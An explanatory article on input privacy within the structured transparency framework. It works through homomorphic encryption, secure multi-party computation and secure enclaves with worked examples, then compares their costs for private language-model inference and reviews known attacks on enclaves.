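# Input Privacy in Structured Transparency: Computing on Data Without Revealing It

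## What input privacy means in structured transparency

Input privacy is the ability to process information that you cannot see, and to let others process your information without revealing it to them. The term comes from structured transparency, a framework that Trask, Bluemke and colleagues set out in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that each party learns what it should and nothing else. Input privacy is the first of the framework's five components.

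A computer service normally has to see data to process it. A translation website reads the document it translates, and a lender's software reads the applicant's bank records. The service can also keep a copy, and the person who sent the data has no technical means of controlling what happens to it. Laws and contracts can punish misuse, but only if someone discovers it. So people either share the data and accept the risk, or withhold it and go without a loan or a medical study. Trask and colleagues argue that this trade-off is less fundamental than it looks, because newer techniques allow some computations without anyone seeing the data.

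### Copying, bundling and oversight

The paper breaks the trade-off down into three problems. The copy problem is the loss of control just described. The bundling problem is that a fact someone needs often comes attached to facts they don't need. In the paper's example, a bartender who checks a driving licence to see whether a customer is old enough to drink also sees the customer's name, address and exact date of birth. The customer can't cut out just the date of birth and hand that over, because a scrap of card would prove nothing. Bundling can be much harder to spot. Detailed readings from a smart electricity meter help a supplier save energy, but also show when a house is occupied and may even show which television channel is on.

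The third problem, recursive oversight, concerns the people who check that data holders behave. For example, a tax auditor has to look at a firm's cash flows in detail to find fraud. The auditor could then misuse the information too, so somebody should presumably check the auditor, and that person also needs access.

The severity of these problems depends on the kind of flow, and the paper distinguishes three. In a messaging flow, an intermediary carries information unchanged from a sender to a recipient. In a service provider flow, someone sends data to a provider, which computes on it and returns a result, such as a translation or a credit score. In an aggregation flow, an organisation combines data from many people into one result, as a census does.

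Input privacy is easiest to provide for messaging, because the carrier doesn't need to read the message. Envelopes have long protected letters, and public-key cryptography protects digital messages. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. The other two flows require somebody to work on the contents, which used to mean trusting a third party who saw everything. Three techniques now offer ways to avoid this. Homomorphic encryption lets a party compute on encrypted data. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read.

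### What the definition requires

The definition at the head of this section is informal. A footnote in the paper gives a stricter version, under which the parties doing the computing learn no inputs, no intermediate values and no outputs, except an output meant for them. Hiding intermediate values matters because they can reveal as much as the inputs. If a computer adds up a list of salaries, the running total after the first entry is the first salary. The clause about outputs rules out a translation service that works on an encrypted document but can read the finished translation.

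Input privacy does not cover what the intended recipient does with the output. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency*, course notes from a non-profit that promotes privacy software, gives the example of a postman who delivers a letter to his mother, who then reads it aloud to him. Input privacy has not failed, because the information flow ended when he delivered the envelope.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also requires that the processing party be unable to derive the inputs from side channels, meaning observable traces of a computation such as how long a query takes or how much power the machine draws. The requirement appears in *How can PETs help with data protection compliance?*, the ICO's guide to privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), the wider family that includes all these tools. A scheme with flawless mathematics can still fail this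 requirement if the program runs slightly longer on some inputs than on others.

Trask and colleagues name several input-privacy tools besides the three main techniques: public-key cryptography, end-to-end encryption, functional encryption (keys that unlock only a chosen function of the data), garbled circuits (a way for two parties to evaluate a scrambled program), oblivious RAM (which hides which parts of memory a program reads), on-device analysis and federated learning (training a shared model on many devices that keep their own data). The ICO's guide, however, lists federated learning as providing no input privacy unless an organisation combines it with something like multi-party computation. The ICO seems to be right, since the updates that each device sends can reveal a good deal about its data.

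Any claim of input privacy also depends on how the parties behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, for example by running the agreed software and then reading through the logs. A malicious party may also break the protocol, for example by sending malformed messages in the hope that the replies will leak information. Protection against semi-honest parties prevents accidental leaks, and it may be enough among organisations with contracts and reputations to lose. Protection against malicious parties is safer but usually takes more computation. An intermediate standard covers "covert" parties, who might cheat successfully but run a known risk of detection.

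The framework's other four components cover what input privacy omits. In the case of a sealed letter, the envelope provides input privacy by stopping the postman from reading the letter.

- Output privacy is protection against working back from a result to the inputs that produced it, or, for the letter, against a reader's deducing what the writer chose to leave out.
- Input verification is assurance that the inputs come from the claimed source or have the claimed attributes, which is the job of the signature.
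- Output verification is assurance that the agreed computation was the one performed. The post office agreed only to deliver the letter unaltered, so an unbroken seal will do.
- Flow governance is control over who may change or authorise the flow, such as who may redirect the letter, or open it if the recipient has died.

The survey *Federated Computing* (2024) uses the same vocabulary and treats input privacy as the answer to the copy problem and output privacy as the answer to the bundling problem. This pairing is slightly too simple, because the driving licence is a case of bundling that is addressed mostly by input verification. The relevant tool is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

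The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* puts input privacy into practice. A website that uses the system learns only whether a visitor meets an age threshold, not the visitor's name or date of birth. Seven countries, including France, Italy and Spain, are piloting it during 2026. In August 2026 the Commission made zero-knowledge proofs mandatory for presenting one's age, with ordinary presentation of the digital document as a fallback. But as van Gend notes in *Europe’s Age Verification Push Raises Privacy Issues Beyond Data Confidentiality* (2026), it is harder to tell whether a zero-knowledge proof really belongs to the person presenting it. Some firms therefore want users to scan a face or fingerprint each time, which many people would consider intrusive.

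### What a secret average still reveals

Suppose three colleagues want to know their mean salary without telling each other what they earn. They use a protocol with perfect input privacy and learn that the mean is 50 (in thousands). Two of them, who earn 40 and 50, then tell each other their salaries. The three salaries must add up to 3 × 50 = 150, so the two can work out that the third earns 150 − 40 − 50 = 60.

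The protocol worked as intended. Cryptographers judge protocols like this against an imaginary, incorruptible accountant, to whom everyone privately sends a number and who announces only the agreed result. A protocol is secure if a cheat can do no more harm in it than with the accountant. The two colleagues could have done the same subtraction with the accountant's answer. Even without sharing information, the one who earns 40 learns that the other two earn 110 between them. If only two people took part, each would learn the other's exact salary.

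The accountant also cannot tell whether the numbers are true. Suppose the colleague who earns 60 enters 90. The protocol returns (40 + 50 + 90) / 3 = 60, and the other two believe the mean is 60. The liar knows that the false figure raised the mean by 10, and so can subtract 10 to recover the true mean of 50. If anything, secrecy makes this easier, since nobody can see the figures and object that 90 looks high. Input verification could prevent it, for example if the employer signed each salary figure and the protocol checked the signatures.

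Larger groups are safer, but an individual's answer can still be exposed. OpenMined describes a course organiser who surveys the ages of 1,000 students under encryption and gets a mean of 27. The organiser then repeats the survey without one student and gets 26.98. That student's age is the difference between the two totals, 1,000 × 27 minus 999 × 26.98, or about 47. (OpenMined's notes give 20, which looks like an arithmetic error.) The organiser could also run the survey once, submit invented ages for the other 999 students, and subtract them from the total. In this second attack, output privacy fails because the inputs weren't verified.

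The main technical defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no result depends much on any one person. In OpenMined's simplified version, each student adds a random number between −100 and 100 to their age before sending it. A student of 65 who draws −70 sends −5, and an organiser who isolates that answer learns very little. Over a large group the noise mostly cancels out. Numbers drawn evenly from that range have a standard deviation of about 58, so with 1,000 students the typical error in the mean is 58 / √1,000, or a little under two years. With three colleagues it would be 58 / √3, or about 33, which is too large for a mean salary of 50 to be useful. Noise therefore doesn't really solve the problem for small groups, which have to decide whether to compute the average at all.

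None of the tools that the ICO credits with input privacy also provides output privacy, and differential privacy provides output privacy but not input privacy. An organisation that wants both has to combine tools.

### Enforcing a flow and choosing one

All of this assumes someone has already decided what each party should learn. The framework takes its idea of a proper flow from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which people share information. Information can therefore flow freely and still respect privacy if it follows those norms. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* gives the example of medical data, which a patient may happily share with a doctor but not with an insurer or an employer.

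The name "structured transparency" came from Eric Drexler, a technology researcher who became a co-author of the revised paper. The work grew out of more than two years of research and conversation around OpenMined and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) later applied the framework to outside scrutiny of AI systems. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) applies it to policing and national security. He imagines AI systems that search rich data inside a secure boundary and report only specific threats, while human investigators get a limited number of narrow queries. Whether such a system would protect citizens depends heavily on who defines a threat, and encryption has no bearing on that.

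Contextual integrity may not settle the matter either. According to *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), a theory that measures flows against existing norms can't be used to condemn a harmful practice once it has become normal. It also has trouble with facts that software infers, such as a person's age guessed from a photograph, because nobody shared the fact. These seem like fair objections to using the theory as the only test, but it is still useful. *When PETs misbehave* (2023) uses it to examine the notion of privacy built into privacy-enhancing technologies and to show how misusing them can violate privacy.

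Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, find that these technologies often fall short when their designers reduce privacy to keeping data confidential. One of their two cases is NeuralHash, the image-matching method in Apple's proposal to check users' photos against known images of child abuse. The other is Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of replacements for the cookies that advertisers use to track people across websites. Both designs hid a lot of raw data. But Apple's proposal would have made people's own phones search their photos on the company's behalf, and with Privacy Sandbox, browsers still helped advertisers target users. Elizabeth Renieris had already warned in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why PETs (privacy-enhancing technologies) may not always be our friends* (2021) that over-reliance on such tools could put privacy at the service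 of surveillance.

The same may happen with age checks. Each zero-knowledge proof discloses almost nothing, but van Gend expects that once proofs become effortless, websites and physical venues everywhere will demand them and turn away anyone who refuses. It's hard to say how likely this is, though the Covid certificates that many European venues required are a fairly close precedent.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that data can be misused even when input privacy and output privacy both hold. In their example, a malevolent actor trains an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption, adds differential privacy, and then uses what the algorithm has learned to manipulate those same people. They call the tools "morally agnostic" and warn that the people with the power to design an information flow may have quite different ideals from the people whose data runs through it.

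## Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation

Homomorphic encryption (HE) preserves some arithmetic, so adding or multiplying two ciphertexts (encrypted values) adds or multiplies the values hidden inside them. The idea is easiest to see in a scheme from *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan, 2010), used here with numbers far too small to be secure.

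### A toy encryption scheme

The secret key is an odd number p, in this case 101. To encrypt a bit m, which is either 0 or 1, the client picks two random whole numbers, a small one called r and a larger one called q, and computes

c = m + 2r + pq.

To decrypt c, the client computes (c mod p) mod 2, which means dividing c by p and checking whether the remainder is odd or even. The remainder, known as the noise, is m + 2r, so it is odd if m is 1 and even if m is 0.

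Suppose the client encrypts 1 twice. With r = 2 and q = 7 the ciphertext is 1 + 4 + 707 = 712, and with r = 3 and q = 5 it is 1 + 6 + 505 = 512. The server receives 712 and 512 but not the key.

- The server adds them and gets 1,224. The client divides by 101 and finds a remainder of 12, which is even, so the answer is 0. That is correct for bits, where 1 + 1 wraps around to 0.
- The server multiplies them and gets 364,544. The remainder is 35, which is odd, so the answer is 1, and 1 × 1 is indeed 1.

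Any computation on digital data breaks down into additions and multiplications of bits. *Fully* homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server do any number of both on encrypted data, and therefore run any program on it.

The noise protects the key. Without it the two ciphertexts would be 707 and 505, and anyone could recover 101 as their greatest common divisor. The greatest common divisor of 712 and 512 is 8, which is no help. (With a key this small an attacker could just try every odd number. The real scheme uses enormous ones.)

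But the noise grows. The two ciphertexts started with noise of 5 and 7, their sum has 12, and their product has 35. If the server multiplies the product by 712 again, the noise reaches 35 × 5 = 175, which is larger than the key. The client's remainder is then 175 − 101 = 74, which is even, so the client reads 0 instead of 1, with no sign of the mistake. A larger key allows a longer calculation, but the noise will still exceed the key if the calculation is long enough.

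### Bootstrapping

The client could clear the noise by decrypting the intermediate result and encrypting it again, but it would have to stay online and do part of the work. Craig Gentry found a way for the server to clear the noise alone, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (2009). The client gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key. Because decryption is a calculation, the server can carry it out homomorphically, using the noisy ciphertext and the encrypted key as inputs, and get a new ciphertext of the same bit. The noise in the new ciphertext comes only from the decryption calculation, however much the old one had accumulated. This step is called bootstrapping, and the server sees neither the key nor the bit.

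Bootstrapping works only if the server starts before the noise passes the limit and the decryption calculation is simple enough to leave room for at least one more operation afterwards. It must also be safe to publish an encryption of a key under that same key, an assumption known as circular security. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, note that every FHE deployment that bootstraps relies on this assumption.

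### From bits to language models

Most work on encrypted AI uses CKKS, a scheme named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It packs a long list of real numbers into one ciphertext and operates on all of them at once, whereas encrypting a neural network's numbers bit by bit would be very slow. Its security depends on the difficulty of the ring learning-with-errors problem, which is to find a secret polynomial s given a random polynomial a and b = a·s + e, where e is a polynomial of small random errors. Routine algebra would recover s if e were absent, but with e included, no efficient method is publicly known at the sizes in use.

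CKKS is approximate, so a client who encrypts 3 may get back 3.0001. Neural networks can usually tolerate errors of that size. Each multiplication uses up one "level" of a ciphertext, and bootstrapping restores the levels. Kanpak and Unat's system, AR-HE, allows 13 levels between bootstraps. One bootstrap takes about 0.37 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, which is roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

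CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers around, but a language model also needs functions such as softmax, which uses exponentials and division to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. Developers replace these functions with polynomials, which are accurate only over a limited range. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Themis that sets these ranges by running the model on sample text and adding a 20% safety margin. An unusual prompt could still push a value outside its range and spoil the answer.

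### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) divides a computation among parties who don't trust each other with their data. Andrew Yao introduced the classic example in *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982). Two millionaires, Alice and Bob, want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. If each has between 1 and 10 million, Yao's solution works roughly as if Alice prepared ten locked boxes, one for each fortune Bob might have. Each box contains the answer to whether Alice is at least that rich. Bob can open only the box for his own fortune, and Alice can't tell which one he opened. He then tells her the answer.

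Preparing an answer for every possible input is impractical when the input is a long document. Practical systems therefore break the computation into small steps, and many of them use secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces that reveal nothing unless enough of them are combined. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) describes the additive version, in which a client sends a random number to server A and sends server B the number that makes the two add up to the secret value. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, say 100. To share the number 3, the client might send 58 to A and 45 to B, since 58 + 45 = 103, which wraps around to 3. Each server sees a number that was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99.

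Addition is easy because the servers don't need to exchange any messages. If the client also shares 4 as 71 and 33, each server adds its own two shares. A gets 129, which wraps to 29, and B gets 78. These add up to 107, which wraps to 7.

Multiplication is harder, because the product depends on A's shares multiplied by B's, and neither server can show its shares to the other. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, after Donald Beaver, who proposed the method in 1991. Before the data arrive, someone creates random numbers a and b and their product c, and shares all three between the servers. Take a = 5, b = 7 and c = 35. To multiply x = 3 by y = 4, the servers do the following:

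1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y.
2. The servers exchange the results and add them up, so that both now know x − a = −2 and y − b = −3.
3. Each server computes its share of the product, using a formula that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, state as xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b). Only one server adds the last term.

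With these numbers the formula gives 35 − 14 − 15 + 6 = 12. Here is one possible set of shares, wrapping around at 100:

| Value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 58 | 45 |
| y = 4 | 71 | 33 |
| a = 5 | 20 | 85 |
| b = 7 | 61 | 46 |
| c = 35 | 90 | 45 |
| xy = 12 | 14 | 98 |

The servers can safely reveal −2 to each other because a is random, so a difference of −2 is equally likely whatever x is. This holds only if a is used once. If the servers reused a = 5 to multiply a secret 8, they would reveal a difference of 3, which is five more than −2, and both would learn that the second secret is five more than the first. Every multiplication therefore needs a new triple.

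The scheme assumes that A and B don't collude. If they pool their shares, they can recover everything, and the client couldn't detect it. It also matters who creates the triples, because anyone who knows that a is 5 and sees the difference of −2 can work out that x is 3. Huang and colleagues point out that non-collusion is hard to guarantee when the servers are in the same place or belong to one provider. Using separate organisations in separate buildings makes non-collusion more credible, but the network between them is slower. In some systems the client acts as one of the two parties, which removes the need for a second trusted server, but the client then has to stay connected and do a lot of the work.

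### The cost of homomorphic encryption

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model processes the whole prompt in one pass, then needs another pass for each additional token of its answer. Published timings often cover only one of these stages. Besides Themis and AR-HE, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) give a good idea of current speeds. Llama-3-8B has 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. GPT-2 small, from 2019, has about 124 million.

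| System | Model | Hardware | Work timed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cachemir (February 2026), Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GPU | one generated token | under 100 s |
| Themis (September 2026), Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one H100 | one pass over 128 tokens | 366.4 s |
| AR-HE (October 2026), Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | one H100 | prompt step | 4,630 s |
| AR-HE (October 2026), Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | one H100 | one generated token | 544 s |
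| TurboFHE (November 2026), You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one H100 | one pass over 128 private and 2 public tokens | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE (November 2026), You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | eight H100s | the same pass | 25.3 s |

At Themis's speed, 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens would take about 4.2 GPU-days, not counting the client's encryption. TurboFHE reduces this to about 1.1 GPU-days. Using eight GPUs shortens the wait but increases the GPU time per prompt from 94.5 to 202 seconds. These figures cover only reading the prompt, so they are closest to the total GPU time for a test in which the model answers with a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

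To generate longer answers, earlier systems return encrypted scores for the possible next tokens, and the client has to decrypt them, choose a token, encrypt it and send it back. AR-HE chooses each token on the server under encryption, so the client can send a prompt and disconnect. At the speeds in the table, a 16-token answer from GPT-2 small would take about three and a half hours. Each generated token requires 1,072 bootstraps, which account for nearly three quarters of the 544 seconds. Without Kanpak and Unat's optimisations, it would require 11,751 bootstraps.

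Cachemir is faster than AR-HE even though its model is some 60 times larger. Cachemir leaves the choice of token to the client, but Kanpak and Unat found that this reduces the server's time by only about 2%. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from how efficiently Cachemir packs numbers into ciphertexts and where it places its bootstraps. If so, AR-HE could become much faster while still keeping the client offline.

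The timed AR-HE runs used random weights, not those of the trained GPT-2. This shouldn't affect the speed, because the sequence of operations is the same whatever the weights are, but it means the runs are little evidence of how well the encrypted model would write. In tests on a smaller model, the encrypted version sometimes picked the second-best token when the top two scores were close. A wrong token then becomes part of the text the model uses to generate everything after it.

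### The cost of multi-party computation

MPC needs much less computation than HE, but the servers have to keep sending each other messages. They can batch many multiplications into one exchange, but functions such as softmax require a long series of exchanges, each of which has to wait for the previous one.

Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of network delay for BERT-Base, an older language model with 110 million weights, on an input of 128 tokens. They measured the computation on NVIDIA A6000 GPUs and modelled the network. With a conventional secret-sharing protocol, the online part took 5.2 seconds on a fast local network. It took 182 seconds on a long-distance network with the same bandwidth but a round trip of 70 milliseconds. The extra time equals about 2,500 round trips, during which expensive hardware mostly sits idle. On a slower long-distance network, the online part took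 232 seconds.

Batching 128 inputs on the fast long-distance network increased the number completed per second 51-fold, but did not produce any individual answer sooner. Batching therefore suits a large set of test questions better than a conversation.

Another way to reduce the waiting is function secret sharing, which splits the function into shares as well as the data. The servers then exchange fewer messages, but they need large single-use keys that someone must generate and deliver beforehand. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, report some of the best recent results for this approach, using two servers with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU each. Processing 128 tokens with GPT-2 took 1.07 seconds and used up 11.9 GB of keys, and each server sent 0.78 GB of data. Processing 64 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B took 10.6 seconds and used up 160 GB of keys.

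These times leave out key delivery. At 1 GB per second, sending the 160 GB of keys for one prompt takes 160 seconds, 15 times as long as the computation itself. A thousand such prompts would need 160 TB of keys. The test machines also had a faster connection than most servers have. Ma and colleagues project that BERT-Base, which took 1.15 seconds in their test, would take 3.4 seconds on an ordinary local network and 9.9 seconds over a longer distance.

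Progress has still been rapid. *From Models to Services* (2026) credits PUMA, a three-party system from 2023, with the first run of a 7-billion-weight model, at about five minutes per generated token.

Whether HE or MPC is faster depends mostly on the network. Huang and colleagues estimated that BERT-Base would take 149 seconds under HE on one A6000, regardless of connection speed. TurboFHE has since run it in 15 seconds on one H100. That is slower than MPC between neighbouring servers, but faster than any of Huang and colleagues' long-distance results for a single input. Processors tend to improve faster than long-distance networks, whose latency is limited by the speed of light, so HE should continue to gain on MPC.

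Systems can also combine the two, using HE for the large matrix multiplications and MPC for functions such as softmax. FESC, built by Zhu and colleagues, does this with a type of model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas part of a standard language model's computation grows with the square of the length. It processed a 2,048-token document in 77 minutes on one A100, an older data-centre GPU. That is slow, but most encrypted systems have never handled a text that long.

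All of these comparisons are rough. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems and finds that only 1 of the 1,891 pairs was directly comparable. The others differed in factors such as the model, the security assumptions or whether preparation time was counted. None of the headline speed-ups came from better cryptography alone. The largest model run under conventional protection in the sample had 13 billion weights, while leading commercial models have hundreds of billions or more than a trillion. For a model of about 70 billion weights, the paper projects minutes to hours of computing per token and terabytes of communication for the initial setup. Secure enclaves have much lower overhead, which largely explains their appeal for big models.

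### What the cryptography leaves open

Themis and AR-HE hide the prompt from a semi-honest server, meaning one that follows the protocol. The server holds the model's weights unencrypted, which is convenient for a company running its own model but means that neither system could hide a model from the operator of a rented server. Themis treats the weights as public and does not try to protect them from the client either. FuseFSS also assumes public weights by default, but secret sharing can split the weights as well, which could allow shared control of a model. The guarantees of Themis and AR-HE exclude side channels.

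Neither system proves which model ran. A server could save money by substituting a smaller model, and the client would still receive a valid ciphertext. The server could also tamper with data it can't read. In the toy scheme, adding 1 to the ciphertext 712 gives 713, which leaves a remainder of 6 and decrypts to 0. The server has flipped the client's bit without knowing what it was. Homomorphic encryption is useful because it lets a server change hidden values, so preventing tampering requires a separate proof that the server did the agreed computation.

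Clients can also undermine their own privacy by sharing decrypted results. The small errors in a decrypted CKKS result carry information about the secret key, and a known attack recovers the key from such results. AR-HE avoids this attack because the client never sends a decrypted result back. An evaluator who published raw scores, or shared them with the company under test, would need to take extra precautions.

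*Maverick* (2026) describes a protocol that can provide both input privacy and verification. Without input privacy, a desktop computer with a 16 GB GPU could use a 400-billion-weight model on a remote server at 24 to 33 tokens per second while checking the server's work. With input privacy, Maverick was 10 to 12 times faster than a rival system in a data centre, but this relied on masks computed in advance, and the number of communication rounds remains a problem. At present, checking a server's work on a large model seems to take far fewer resources than hiding the question from it.

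## Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave computes on unencrypted data, which makes it much faster than homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation. The processor decrypts data as it arrives from memory and encrypts it again on the way out. The hardware keeps the data private by blocking access by the machine's operating system, administrators and other customers. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes this as a separation of roles in which a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

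The main versions for servers are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP. Each protects a whole virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others.

### How attestation works

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented server without letting the cloud company see them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps required before the analysis.

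1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
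3. As the software loads, each layer measures the next one before handing over control. Measuring means computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes. This is the attestation. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, which ties the hospital's encrypted connection to that particular enclave.
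5. The hospital checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also looks for a random number that it sent a moment earlier, because otherwise someone could send it an old report.
6. If everything matches, the hospital sends the records.

The cloud company's software never has access to the memory key. According to Intel (2026), the main memory key on its chips combines a secret fused in at manufacture with a value that changes at each restart. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

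### What a matching hash proves

If the cloud company supplies both the program and the expected hash, a match proves only that the company is running the program it chose. Publishing the source code doesn't solve this, because two people who compile the same code often get slightly different files, which have different hashes. For instance, the compiler may have recorded the date in the file.

A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical file and therefore an identical hash. The hospital can compile the code itself or leave that to an auditor. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

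A matching hash doesn't show that the software is safe. If the approved program copies patient records to an outside address, the enclave will still run it and produce a valid attestation. If the operating system accepts remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the hospital has checked the report. Enclave developers therefore use stripped-down systems with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and restrict the messages that applications can send out. Intel also warns that other software on the machine can use timing to work out which parts of memory an enclave is using, so careful developers make sure that secret values don't affect which addresses the program accesses.

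Someone still has to read the code that remains in the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantees to hold. It includes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the application itself. A flaw in any of them could expose the data.

### Adding a GPU

TDX and SEV-SNP protect the main processor and its memory, but large AI models run on GPUs. The NVIDIA H100 has its own confidential mode, which works only if the host processor provides TDX, SEV-SNP or something similar (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025). The processor enclave and the GPU encrypt the data that travels between them, because the operator could otherwise read it.

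The user then has two reports to check, one for the processor and its software and one for the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the newer B200 GPU releases the session keys only after attestation succeeds. When a model is spread over several GPUs, they also encrypt the traffic among themselves. AMD's Trusted I/O feature uses an industry-wide protocol to extend an enclave to accelerators, network cards and storage.

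### Replacing multi-party computation

Two parties who distrust each other, such as Yao's millionaires Alice and Bob, can also share an enclave. Alice rents a server and starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Alice and Bob each read the program and check the attestation, then send their numbers over separate encrypted connections. Alice can switch the enclave off but can't see the data inside it.

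The enclave takes the place of the imaginary accountant in the salary example. It needs no secret shares or Beaver triples, and the two sides exchange almost no messages, so it can run programs far too large for MPC. The usual limits on input privacy still apply. For example, Bob could lie about his fortune.

Both parties also have to approve all the code. If Alice kept part of the program secret, Bob couldn't rule out that it hid his number somewhere in the output. This is awkward for AI companies, whose code for running a model may be as secret as its weights.

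### The cost in speed

In 2023, NVIDIA put the H100's overhead at less than 5%. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from under 1% to around 40%. A third GPU paper, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), reports tests on a rented cloud machine by staff at Anonym, a part of Mozilla.

| Measured by | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
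|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | answering prompts, 7-billion-weight model | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | answering prompts, 30-billion-weight model | 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | one H100 | switching between three models | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | answering prompts, software as shipped | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | answering prompts, tuned software | under 1% |
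| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | answering prompts, 229-billion-weight model, tuned software | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | training | 10–13% |

The H100 figures are relative to the unprotected speed. Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1% for the same runs because they divide by the slower, protected speed. They also found that the first token took 21.8% and 27.8% longer to arrive. But they sent requests several times faster than the server could complete them, and the average wait was over four and a half minutes even without protection. Most of that wait was presumably queueing, so these two percentages are a poor guide to the delay on a server with spare capacity.

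Almost all the overhead comes from communication, since the GPU's own calculations are about as fast as without protection. Every instruction the processor sends to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds on the B200. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of text generation that used 181 separate instructions, and protection lengthened it from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled the instructions into one submission, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. They work for the company Confidential.ai, so they have a stake in the findings, but their explanation accounts for why results vary so much.

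Encryption adds more overhead to workloads that move more data between devices. Switching models is slow because the whole model, 16 to 27 GB in the H100 test, has to cross the encrypted link each time. Training also adds overhead because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted results. When several GPUs share the work, long prompts with short answers have more overhead than short prompts with long answers, because reading the prompt involves more traffic between GPUs. A test with long questions and one-letter answers therefore has relatively high overhead.

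Even a 40% loss is small compared with the slowdown from homomorphic encryption, which is still more than a hundredfold on an H100 with TurboFHE.

### Whom the user has to trust

The hospital no longer has to trust the cloud company with its data, but it does have to trust the chip maker. If the secrets in the chip leak, or the chip maker mishandles the keys behind its certificates, an attestation proves nothing. Using a GPU usually means trusting two chip makers, such as Intel and NVIDIA.

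The lowest layers of software are especially hard to verify because Intel and AMD keep their processors' firmware closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues argue that this risk is limited because the firmware is the same for every customer, which makes it hard for an operator to target one of them, and because a user can refuse to deal with a chip whose firmware is out of date. This argument is reasonable for deliberate sabotage but weaker for mistakes, since a bug in shared firmware affects everyone. Tom's Hardware describes a flaw called Fabricked, which researchers presented in a paper for the USENIX Security 2026 conference. Without physical access, a malicious cloud host could use it to gain full access to the memory of supposedly protected AMD machines and forge their attestation reports.

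Finally, the chip maker and the machine's operator must not collude. This resembles the assumption in secret sharing that servers A and B won't pool their shares. It's arguably more believable here, since a chip maker that helped one cloud company spy would risk its whole server business. But a government might be able to compel both companies to cooperate.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack on enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that they extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine using physical access to the server and equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000. With the keys, they could pass off unprotected machines as protected ones. They ran GPU work outside any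 enclave and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. AMD's SEV-SNP was also vulnerable.

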